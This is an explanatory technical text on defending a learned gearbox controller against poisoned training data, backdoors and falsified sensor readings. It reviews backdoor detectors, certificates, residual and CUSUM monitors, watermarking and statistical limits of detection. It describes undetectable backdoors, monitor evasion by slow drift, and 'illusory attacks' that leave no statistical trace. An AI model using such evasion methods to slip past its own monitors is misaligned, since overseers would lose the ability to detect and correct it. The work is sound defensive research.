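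A signature also can't show that a file was trustworthy when someone signed it. If a speed sensor gave false readings during the recorded drives, the team has signed false data. The same problem arises with insiders and suppliers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, warn that people with legitimate access can plant triggers more easily than outsiders, and that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and pre-trained models it uses. *TrojDRL* argues against outsourcing the training of deep reinforcement learning agents, since a backdoor can come from the trainer or even the training environment.

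### Tests on the training data

Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that checking training data is easier offline, when the whole data set is available. Ranges and skewness are fairly easy to check, but independence, identical distribution and proximity are hard.

The gearbox team can add checks based on physics. With the clutch engaged, road speed is proportional to engine speed in any one gear, so the adversary who lowered only the road-speed reading would make the two recorded speeds inconsistent. The team can also recompute every reward from the recorded speeds, using a trusted copy of the reward code. These tests run quickly, but they require someone who knows what the data should look like.

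Tests that look for abnormal samples fail when each poisoned sample is plausible on its own. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran to study backdoors, built many such cases to test detectors. For one set of PDF malware classifiers, its evaluators left the labels of the poisoned samples unchanged and kept only changes that still corresponded to a valid PDF. In a game where an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could also occur by chance, so no test of the observations would have flagged it. However, the evaluators had also changed the rewards, so recomputing them would have exposed the tampering.

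### Retraining on subsets

A team can also divide the drives into ten groups, train ten policies that each leave out one group, and compare their actions. If one supplier's drives are poisoned and all fall into one group, the policy trained without them should act differently from the others in some states. The team would then know which group to inspect, but this method requires ten training runs.

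Disagreement alone is weak evidence of tampering, because policies also differ by chance, as they did among the agents that Corsi and colleagues tested. Policies can also agree despite tampering. A backdoor changes the action only when the trigger is present, so a comparison on ordinary drives would miss it. If the adversary altered the shared reward code or spread the poison over all ten groups, every policy may have the same fault.

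### Inspecting the finished policy

The gearbox's table is small enough to inspect completely. It covers 2,015 states, which are the combinations of 31 speeds (0 to 30 m/s in whole metres per second), 13 engine-speed bins (each 500 RPM wide, below 6,500 RPM) and five gears. An analyst can list the preferred action in each state and compare it with the safety rules. The policy has no memory, so a trigger can't consist of a sequence of readings. An analyst can't make such a complete list for a large neural network with memory.

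TrojAI tested how well inspection can detect tampering in neural networks. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on policies the teams had not seen. Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's parameters. It is fast but works less well on larger networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the suspected behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but needs much more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

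The table shows three of the reinforcement learning rounds. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored policy as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Trigger | Policies | Detectors counted | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid with randomly placed lava | A cross of lava squares | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Remember an object and find it again | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
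| Drive a simulated robot to a target | Bystanders moving in set positions around it | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

The trigger in the driving task, objects that flank or follow the robot, is a good example of Al-Eryani's truthful adversary. The robot's sensors report these objects correctly, and the robot then heads for the obstacle it should avoid.

These averages are inflated because Reese and colleagues counted only detectors that had already passed a quality threshold, normally an AUC of at least 0.85. Some policies were also much harder to judge than others. In the memory task, only 5 of 17 verdicts were right for one wall pattern. In the driving task, detectors were right about 94% of the time on policies with lower success rates but 84% on those that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time. A competent attacker's policy would probably be in the harder group.

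The teams also had example policies, both clean and backdoored, to use in developing their detectors. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to these examples and often worked poorly on other kinds of model. A car manufacturer with one policy from one supplier has no such examples. The attacker may also be able to run published detectors and deliver only a policy that passes.

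Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of backdoored policies and 5% of clean ones, and that one policy in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 policies, it would flag 95 backdoored ones and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it either. TrojAI found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that clean models had learned from their training data and that detectors wrongly flagged as backdoors. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) found none in its own untampered agents, by its own criteria. But KataGo's weakness to the ring attack behaves much like a trigger, and nobody planted it. The distinction matters little for safety, since both kinds need repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that existing repair methods reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that a backdoor is gone, so retraining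 from trusted data seems better for a controller as small as the gearbox's.

Research on reinforcement learning since then has mostly tried to cover more kinds of trigger. *PolicyGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that are patterns in the observation from those that consist of another agent's behaviour, and notes that two earlier defences each handle only one kind. A third, SHINE, handles both but needs a complete episode before it can identify the suspicious steps, which could be too late if the policy is driving a car. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy's outputs instead. It reports that backdoors consistently shift the distribution of a policy's actions, even when the trigger is absent, and that its method outperforms earlier ones. However, cryptographers have shown that backdoors in classifiers need not shift the outputs in this way, so such a shift may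 not be a dependable sign of every backdoor in a policy.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. An inspector who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find such an input without the secret key.

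The other result is that, for certain training methods, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can then tell the resulting network from one trained honestly on the same data, even with access to all the weights and those random numbers.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. These assumptions are standard in cryptography, and much of the internet's security relies on similar ones, but nobody has proved them. The theorems are about classifiers, but a policy that chooses between three gear commands does much the same job at each step, so a gearbox team has little reason to think the results don't apply to its policy.

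The random numbers matter because poisoned labels cannot hide a backdoor in the same way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an adversary who can influence training only through the labels. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn the rule by running the same training procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the poisoned model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no setting produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

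This offers limited reassurance, because a defender who suspects nothing has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does show which routes for tampering provenance controls have to block. If the team generates its own random numbers and controls the training software and the weights, an adversary who can only change labels can't use the cryptographic method.

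### Certificates against poisoned data

A certificate proves that a limited amount of poisoned data could not have changed a decision, without anyone having to find the poison. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides such certificates for offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from recorded runs.

Their method divides the recorded runs into u groups and trains a separate subpolicy on each. A fixed rule assigns each run to a group based only on that run, so changing one run can't move the others to different groups. In operation, all the subpolicies vote and the system takes the action with the most votes.

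Let K be the number of runs that an adversary adds or removes. Replacing a run counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. K changes can affect at most K subpolicies, and each affected subpolicy can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The action is therefore safe from the poison if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2K.

Suppose 50 gearbox subpolicies vote 38 for "stay" and 12 for "shift up". The difference is 26, so the decision would stay the same under up to K = 12 changes to the training data, which allows for twelve added drives or six replaced ones. If the data was already poisoned when the team counted the votes, undoing up to twelve changes wouldn't alter the decision either. If the car counts the votes as it drives, the certificate also applies when a trigger appears.

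Splitting the data into 50 groups means training 50 subpolicies, each on a fiftieth of the data, and running all 50 in the car. In the experiments, using more groups generally made the defense tolerate more poison, but each subpolicy then learns from less data.

Some states are much easier to attack than others because the vote is close. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up votes from several recent steps. This helped in the video game Freeway, where the best action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. In Breakout and a highway driving task, counting each step separately was often better. Pooled votes would probably cause trouble for the gearbox too, because it stays in the same gear most of the time and older votes for "stay" could delay an upshift when the engine is close to its limit.

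The certificate guarantees only that the action is unchanged, so the action could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues can also compute a lower bound on the total reward of a run, but they assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true on a road. They warn users not to rely on the guarantee if an adversary can change many runs or the training algorithm itself. One bad speed sensor in the test car could falsify every recorded drive, far exceeding a budget of twelve.

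### When the controller keeps learning

Each of these checks applies to one policy at one time. If the gearbox learns on the road, its table stops matching the signed one after the first update. The controller could sign its own updates, but this would show only that the controller made them, not that the readings behind them were true. *TrojDRL* warns that continuous learners need to resist attack much better before anyone uses them where adversaries can reach the learning process.

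Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest rechecking only what each update affects. If the policy met its specification at the start and every change passes the check, it still meets the specification after any number of changes. This works well for the table, where one update alters one entry. If the specification required "shift up" to be the preferred action in third gear above 5,500 RPM, the check would reject the adversary's fifth false update. In a neural network, one update can alter the action in almost any state, so there is no short list of states to recheck.

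Limiting the size of each update can slow an attack. If no single update may change an entry by more than 0.1, the adversary needs 21 false updates instead of five. It is better to limit how far each entry can move from its approved value. If that limit is 0.9, "shift up" can't fall below 7.1 and "stay" can't rise above 6.9, however long the attack lasts. In general, a limit of c preserves the approved choice in every state where the best entry exceeds the next by more than 2c. The limit also restricts legitimate learning, so the gearbox may adapt less well to a worn clutch.

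Another option is to let a copy of the policy learn while the approved version drives. The team periodically freezes the copy, repeats the tests and releases it if it passes. This keeps poisoned updates away from the gearbox until the next review, though the tests still have the same blind spots. The adversary also gets a new chance at each review. If a test catches 90% of bad policies and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that it will miss at least one of 20. The team should therefore stop the learning and investigate if a test fails.

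Rollback, or returning to an earlier approved policy, works only if the team has a copy from before the poisoning began, which may have been months before anyone noticed. Storing the individual updates as well as the policies is useful because Q-learning can learn from drives that a different policy controlled. The team can therefore restore an old table and replay the later updates without the suspicious ones. But if an alarm alone can trigger a rollback, an adversary can use false alarms to stop the gearbox from learning.

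## Testing during operation for signs of an adversary

An adversary can start falsifying sensor readings long after the team has approved the policy and its training data. A detector is a test that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when the readings look unlike those of an unattacked car. This is the closest thing to a direct check of AD3, but it can miss an attack that doesn't make the readings unusual.

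### An alarm as a hypothesis test

A detector chooses between a null hypothesis H₀, that the car is not under attack, and an alternative H₁, that it is. It can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or detect one too late. An alarm that comes after the engine has passed 6,000 RPM doesn't protect the engine.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines the run length as the number of measurements that an unattacked system produces before an alarm. The false alarm rate is one divided by the average run length. If a detector tests ten times a second and has an average run length of 36,000, it raises about one false alarm per hour of driving.

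To set the alarm threshold, the team only needs to know how readings behave under H₀, which it can measure on its own cars. Readings under H₁ are harder to characterize. If the team knew the distribution of attacked readings, it could calculate how much more probable each reading is under attack than under H₀ and build a very powerful test from that ratio. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, point out that an adversary may produce any sequence, so a detector that assumes a particular distribution may miss many attacks. They define H₁ as any change in the mean or the covariance (the spread of the errors and how they vary together). A detector built this way needs no list of attacks, but it can't distinguish an attack from a fault.

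### Range and novelty checks

Van Wesel and Goodloe propose the two detectors that take the least computation, which check single inputs for range and novelty. A range check can also limit the change between readings, since engine speed, for example, can't jump by 2,000 RPM without a gear change.

For a novelty check, the gearbox team could count how often each of the table's 2,015 states came up in training and raise an alarm in any state that never did. When the inputs are continuous, a simple score is the distance from the observation o to the nearest training observation oᵢ,

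d(o) = min ‖o − oᵢ‖, over all i.

Neither check would catch the attack that holds the engine-speed reading 5% low, because ordinary sensor errors have produced the same combination of speed, engine speed and gear many times in training. Van Wesel and Goodloe also consider the novelty check ill-suited to online learners, because an online learner's training data is not well defined. Once the learner has trained on a false reading, the check no longer treats that reading as new.

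### Comparing measurements with predictions

A more sensitive detector predicts each measurement and examines the error. Murguia and Ruths use a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the system's state. At each step the filter predicts the next state from the current estimate and the command, then corrects the prediction using the new measurement. The residual is

r = y − ŷ,

where y is the list of measurements received and ŷ the list predicted. Without an attack, r has mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ. The chi-square test combines all the residuals into one number,

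z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

and raises an alarm if z is too large. For a single sensor, z is the squared residual divided by its variance, so a threshold of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations. With m sensors and no attack, z averages m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, z follows a chi-square distribution, from which the team can read off the threshold for any false alarm rate.

A detector for the gearbox doesn't need a full model of the car. It can compare the reading from the tachometer (the engine-speed sensor) with the engine speed inferred from wheel speed and gear, using the same relation between road speed and engine speed that helps to check the training data. Suppose each of these two values has an error that is equally likely to be anywhere within ±5%, and all the errors are independent. Each error then has a standard deviation of 5/√3, or 2.9%, and the difference between the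 two has a standard deviation of 4.1%.

A three-standard-deviation test on single readings would need a difference of more than 12.2%. Two errors of at most 5% can never differ by more than 10%, so the test would never raise an alarm while both readings stay within their stated accuracy. Averaging n differences reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √n and lowers the threshold with it. If an adversary holds the tachometer 5% low, the average difference is 5%, and the alarm depends on the scatter of the wheel sensor:

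| Readings averaged | Alarm threshold | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | None |
| 3 | 7.1% | About 11% |
| 6 | 5.0% | About 50% |
| 12 | 3.5% | About 96% |

The delay is a problem because only eleven readings separate 5,500 RPM from 6,000, so a twelve-reading average produces a result at about the moment the engine passes its limit. An adversary can also over-rev the engine on about one upshift in four by falsifying only the last six readings. The twelve-reading average then includes at least six accurate readings and raises an alarm only about 16% of the time.

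False alarms limit how far the team can lower the threshold. Without an attack, the twelve-reading test raises an alarm about once in 400 tests. If a trip includes 100 such tests, roughly one trip in five has a false alarm. Reducing this to one trip in 100 requires a threshold of about 3.9 standard deviations. At that threshold, the twelve-reading test detects the attack only about 69% of the time. The team would have to average about twenty readings to bring the detection rate back to 99%.

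The same test would usually catch the miscalibrated tachometer that always reads 4.5% low, which is useful even though nobody has attacked that car.

### Adding up small differences

Fixed groups of twelve readings are awkward because an attack may start in the middle of one. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids this by keeping a running total. In Murguia and Ruths's version,

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b),

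where k numbers the readings. The detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero when S exceeds a threshold τ. The bias b has to be larger than the average of z without an attack, or the total would keep growing until it caused a false alarm. Murguia and Ruths recommend using past measurements in this way particularly against small, persistent attacks.

For the gearbox it is better not to square the difference, because its direction is the main clue. Let d_k be the percentage by which the tachometer reads below the speed inferred from the wheels, and set b to 2.5:

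S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + d_k − 2.5).

Without an attack, each reading lowers the total by 2.5 on average, though never below zero. If an adversary keeps the tachometer reading 5% low, each reading raises the total by 2.5 on average. With τ = 20, the alarm goes off after about nine such readings, and false alarms are a few thousand readings apart. A second total with the opposite sign would detect readings that are too high.

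An adversary who keeps the error well below 2.5% will rarely trigger this detector. That is acceptable in the gearbox example because an error of 2.5% still lets the policy shift at 5,900 RPM. The team should choose b and τ based on how much harm an undetected error could do and how many false alarms the team can tolerate.

The scatter of the residuals is another clue. While the adversary holds the tachometer reading exactly 5% low, the tachometer's random error disappears, and the standard deviation of the difference falls from 4.1% to 2.9%. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of randomness to the usual threshold and CUSUM tests. The added test restricts an adversary who tries to hold the residual just below the alarm threshold, but an adversary who knows about the monitor could add artificial scatter.

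### Which sensor is wrong

When the tachometer and the wheel sensor disagree, the comparison doesn't show which reading is false. A third estimate of engine speed, such as a count of ignition pulses, would help identify it. If the other two estimates agree with each other but not with the tachometer, the tachometer reading is the most likely to be false. But an adversary who can falsify two sensors consistently can make the correct reading look false.

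With many sensors, the pattern of alarms can be ambiguous. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that builds a graph of which sensors contribute to which estimated quantities, then uses the detectors' alerts to update the probability that each sensor is under attack. When several explanations remain plausible, the method can probe the system for more evidence. The method needs estimates of how often each detector raises a false alarm and how often it misses an attack, and the miss rate is hard to know for an attack nobody has seen.

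### A secret signal in the commands

Replay attacks, in which an adversary records normal measurements and later sends them to the controller in place of current ones, are particularly hard to detect with residual tests. The recorded values came from the real system, so their range, scatter and relationship to each other look normal.

Physical watermarking, also called dynamic watermarking, adds a small, secret random signal to the actuator command and checks whether the measurements contain the response. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea on a system with one variable:

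y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·u[t] + w[t].

Here y is the true output, u the command, w random noise, and a and b known constants. The controller chooses a command g[t], and the actuator applies u[t] = g[t] + e[t], where e[t] is the secret signal. If the sensor reports z, the detector calculates

r[t+1] = z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·(g[t] + e[t]).

When the sensor is honest, z equals y and everything cancels except the noise w, which has nothing to do with e. A recording contains the response to an old secret signal e′ instead. If the ordinary commands were similar at both times, then

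r = w′ + b(e′ − e),

where w′ is the noise at the time of the recording. The residual is now correlated with the current secret signal. This is the correlation that *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) proposes to detect, for example with a chi-square test.

The size of the correlation follows from the last formula. If σ_e and σ_w are the standard deviations of the secret signal and the noise, it is

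ρ = −bσ_e / √(σ_w² + 2b²σ_e²).

A three-standard-deviation test has an even chance of catching the replay after about 9/ρ² readings. That is 54 readings if the signal's effect on the output is half as large as the noise, and more than 900 if the effect is a tenth as large. A stronger signal speeds up detection but worsens control, because it adds random errors to the actuator's movements. For linear systems, engineers can calculate the effect of a replay exactly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the evaluation of detection and of the drop in control performance to nonlinear systems, and its watermark requires no change to the existing controller or detector.

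A gearbox can delay an upshift by a secret interval, though it can't shift up by a small random amount. The engine speed should then drop at the delayed moment, whereas a replayed recording would show the drop at the wrong time. In the example, delaying the shift by one reading reduces the margin below 6,000 RPM by 50 RPM. An online learner already does something similar when it takes random actions to explore, provided the adversary can't predict them.

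The watermark would not catch the adversary who makes the tachometer read 5% low, because a reading that is 95% of the true one still drops when the gear changes. Watermarking detects measurements that no longer respond to the commands, and an adversary who only scales the true measurement preserves most of that response.

### A watermark for camera images

The calculation above needs a formula for how measurements respond to commands, but none is available for a controller that works from camera images. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to replace the formula.

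One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Another predicts how this list will change over the next few steps, given the command, including the secret signal. The residual is the difference between the predicted lists and those computed from the images that arrive. A version of CUSUM for lists of numbers adds up the residuals and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large.

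Parameshwaran and colleagues derive that replaying a recording from a similar situation leaves the residual's average approximately the same and increases only its spread. A detector that looked for a lasting shift in one direction would therefore find little.

They also calculate the probability c that a replay is under way. After each test,

c_new = c·κ₁ / [c·κ₁ + (1 − c)·κ₀],

where κ₁ and κ₀ are the probability densities of the latest evidence with and without a replay. If c was 1% and the evidence is 20 times more likely under a replay, c rises to about 17%. A learned policy uses c to decide how strong the secret signal should be, so that the robot doesn't have to accept strong interference all the time. If c stays high, a supervisor stops the robot.

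The method can calculate κ₁ because it assumes one type of attack. Murguia and Ruths warn against such assumptions, and this one is quite restrictive. It assumes that the adversary can watch and replace the camera images but can't observe the secret signal, and that the robot's measurements of its own position and speed are trustworthy. The demonstration uses a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. An adversary who edits live images instead of replaying old ones could keep most of the response to the watermark, and the derivation for replays would not apply.

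### Learned detectors of unusual behaviour

A detector can also learn what a controller normally does and look for departures. *PolicyGuard* applies this approach to backdoors. It fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. This statistical model gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and the uncertainty grows when a combination of state and action is unlike anything in those episodes. The model needs a complete episode as input, so at each step the detector joins the events so far to the endings of recorded episodes and averages the resulting uncertainties.

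On seven games, PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's behaviour. The experiments also included hard-coded backdoors, in which an ordinary "if" statement switches to a separate harmful policy. On these, PolicyGuard reached 0.868 and 0.878, while four rival methods did no better than guessing, with an AUC close to 0.5. This seems to be an advantage of observing behaviour during operation, since detection doesn't depend on how the adversary stored the backdoor.

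The false alarm rate is much less encouraging. Against Q-Inception, a recent attack, the detector caught 75% of the triggered steps in one game and 80% in another, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. Episodes could last 200 steps, which would mean about 20 false alarms, too many for a car to switch to a fallback each time. The detector's performance also dropped significantly when random noise in the observations exceeded a certain size, which is a concern if it has to work with ageing sensors.

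PolicyGuard's evaluation includes an adaptive attack. The attackers had access to the Gaussian process and weakened the harmful actions until their uncertainty matched that of normal behaviour. They then tried to train a backdoor that produced these actions. When they poisoned up to 40% of the training, the agent did not learn the backdoor. With more poisoning, the backdoor worked better, but the agent played much worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. This is better evidence than tests against known attacks, though it covers only two games and one strategy for evading the detector.

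### When normal behaviour changes

All these detectors need a baseline for normal behaviour, which becomes outdated if the controller keeps learning or the car wears. Recalculating the baseline from recent data can correct this, but an adversary can exploit the recalculation.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied the problem in groups of language-model agents that exchange answers to questions, where the correct answers to some questions change over time. The detector raises an alarm when a measure of the group's behaviour moves more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference period. With a fixed reference period, it repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned. When the reference period always covered the last 200 steps, these false alarms mostly disappeared.

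The researchers then made one agent give a useless reply with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the detector raised several alarms. When it took 800 steps, the measure stayed mostly within its limits because the limits moved with it. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level than after the fast attack.

Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a detector flags a lasting shift at more than its false alarm rate only until the shift fills the reference window. A CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its baseline from a moving window. Helm and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary.

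These were not physical controllers, but the argument about the moving baseline also applies to physical ones. Suppose the gearbox detector compares each trip with the average of the previous 200, and an adversary lowers the tachometer reading by another 0.01% each trip. The reading is only about 1% below the recent average on any trip, but after 420 trips it is 4.2% low, which is enough to over-rev the engine.

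A detector for the gearbox can avoid this by using the ratio between engine speed and wheel speed. That ratio depends on the number of teeth on the gears, which doesn't change as the car ages, so the detector needs no moving baseline. Other quantities, such as how quickly the car accelerates in each gear, change with load and wear. For those, the team can let the baseline move within a fixed limit, as with the entries in the learner's table.

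### Combining monitors of separate assumptions

AD3 is only one of the assumptions behind a safety argument, and a car may need monitors for several. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine the outputs of such monitors into one estimate of whether a proof of safety still applies.

Their method has three steps. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if a logical combination of assumptions holds, for example "A₁ and A₂". They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds. They calibrate each monitor on recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held, adjusting its outputs so that, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs with a formula. For two independent assumptions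 that must both hold, the simplest choice is the product, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove that the combined monitor's average calibration error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₁ is an upper bound on how often safe behaviour falls outside the model, e₂ is an upper bound on how often safe behaviour in the model falls outside the assumptions, and e₃ is the monitor's average calibration error for the assumptions.

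The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. The first was an underpowered car that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One assumption was about its starting position and sensor errors, and the other was that it moved as the model predicted. The researchers sometimes made the hill steeper than the model allowed. The second system was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin gets stuck. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle.

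The table shows how well each estimate predicted safety. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Estimate | Car: AUC | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of A₁ alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Monitor of A₂ alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
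| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

Every combination had a higher AUC for predicting safety than either monitor alone. The last two methods also need recordings of both monitors running together, whereas separate teams can develop monitors for the product. The assumptions were relevant to safety, since when they failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the vehicle in 6%.

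Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. At its worst, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. That removed the problem for the vehicle but hardly helped with the car, where one monitor's outputs above 90% became less reliable. They suggest using such estimates as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

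### Calibration under attack

Could the gearbox team add a monitor for AD3 and multiply its output with the others? The method assumes that the starting state, the system's behaviour and its measurement errors come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Calibration describes frequencies in that distribution, so an output of 0.95 means that the assumption held in about 95% of similar recorded cases.

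An adversary who knows the monitor can look for false readings that make it output 0.95 while the assumption is false. If the adversary finds some, the assumption holds in none of the cases they create, however well the monitor did on the recordings. The gap between the monitor's output and how often the assumption holds in those cases is the same kind of gap as the one between the benign failure rate p and the worst case p_B.

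If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, they hold together at least 80% of the time, however they are related. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, which is too high by at most one percentage point. An adversary can, however, make the 90% figures themselves wrong.

The team could add attacked runs to the calibration data. This would calibrate the monitor for that mixture of attacks and ordinary driving, which is useful if attackers reuse old methods. But the team has to choose what share of the runs to attack, and the output depends strongly on that choice. A new attack, or a change in how often attacks happen, would make the calibration wrong again. Ruchkin and colleagues' method therefore seems well suited to steep hills and stuck fins, where the fixed distribution is a reasonable approximation, but its output should not count as the probability that AD3 holds.

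### What an alarm or silence means

As with the backdoor detectors, the meaning of an alarm depends on how common attacks are, and so does the meaning of silence. Let q be the share of trips under attack, d the share of attacked trips on which the detector raises an alarm, and f the share of ordinary trips with a false alarm. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | alarm) = qd / [qd + (1 − q)f],

P(attack | silence) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

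Suppose one trip in 10,000 is under attack and f is 1%. The table shows how the result depends on d.

| Attacks that cause an alarm | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and a test detects 99% of attacks. An alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 100, so 99 alarms in 100 are still false. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in a million, which looks very reassuring.

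The last row describes an adaptive attack that causes an alarm no more often than ordinary driving does. The detector's output then gives no information about that attack, so the chance of an attack stays at 1 in 10,000 whether or not there is an alarm, and however many trips pass without one.

The value of seeing no alarm therefore depends on d, which varies with both the detector and the attack. A team can measure d only for attacks it has tried. If the team reports "99% detection" in a safety case, it should name those attacks and say whether their designers knew about the detector.

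Lowering the false alarm rate makes alarms more informative. If f were 1 in 10,000 trips and d stayed at 99%, an alarm would mean about an even chance of an attack. To reach both rates with 100 tests per trip, the gearbox detector would have to average about thirty readings per test, and the engine would pass 6,000 RPM long before the detector had collected them.

Counting alarms across a fleet doesn't solve the problem either. A million ordinary trips would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and that number would typically vary by about 100 by chance. If 100 of the trips were under attack and the detector caught 99 of them, the total would rise by only 98. The manufacturer could not recognise the attacks from the total, so someone would have to examine individual cars, for instance by comparing each tachometer with a reference instrument that the adversary can't reach.

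## Adversaries that leave no statistical trace

Better detectors can catch more attacks, but only up to a limit. If an observer sees the same distribution of observations from an attacked car as from an unattacked one, no test can tell them apart, however long it runs. Researchers have worked out versions of this limit for learned controllers, physical systems in general, and classifiers. Each version has its own conditions, which a team should check before applying it to their system.

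### The limit on any test

Let P₀ be the distribution of everything the observer records on a trip without an attack, and P₁ the distribution on a trip with one. Any detector amounts to a rule about which records cause an alarm. Call its false alarm rate α and the share of attacks it misses β. If P₀ and P₁ are the same, the detector raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack, so

α + β = 1.

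A detector does no better than a weighted coin against an adversary that leaves no statistical trace. A team can still choose a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detector will then miss 99% of attacks.

If the two distributions differ slightly, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much:

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(q) ln[P₀(q) / P₁(q)], summed over all possible records q.

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a bound from information theory that every test obeys:

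α ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / β] ≤ KL(P₀‖P₁).

The left side is zero when α + β = 1 and grows as the test improves on guessing. If an attack produces a divergence of 0.01 per trip, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most about 3% of attacked trips. Divergences add up across independent trips, so a test that examines 100 attacked trips together has a total divergence of 1 and could catch the attack up to 65% of the time. With 1,000 trips, the bound hardly restricts the test.

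Enough data can reveal a small trace, but a divergence of zero stays zero however many trips the observer adds. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that, for the same reason, no finite assessment can rule out an adversary who stays inactive until the assessment is over.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the divergence to design "illusory attacks", which falsify a controller's observations while keeping the divergence within a chosen limit ε. In a perfect illusory attack, ε is zero.

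In the smallest example, a run consists of a single decision. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The controller observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the run ends with a reward that depends on the state and the action.

An adversary who always reports the wrong state misleads the controller every time. But the controller then sees A in two thirds of runs instead of one third, which an observer would notice after a few dozen runs. The perfect illusory attack always reports A as B, but reports B as A only half the time. The controller then sees the states with these frequencies:

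P(sees A) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,

P(sees B) = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Both match the true frequencies, so the observations contain no evidence of the attack even after a million runs. The controller is still wrong about the state in two thirds of the runs. The adversary lets it be right in the other third to stay undetectable.

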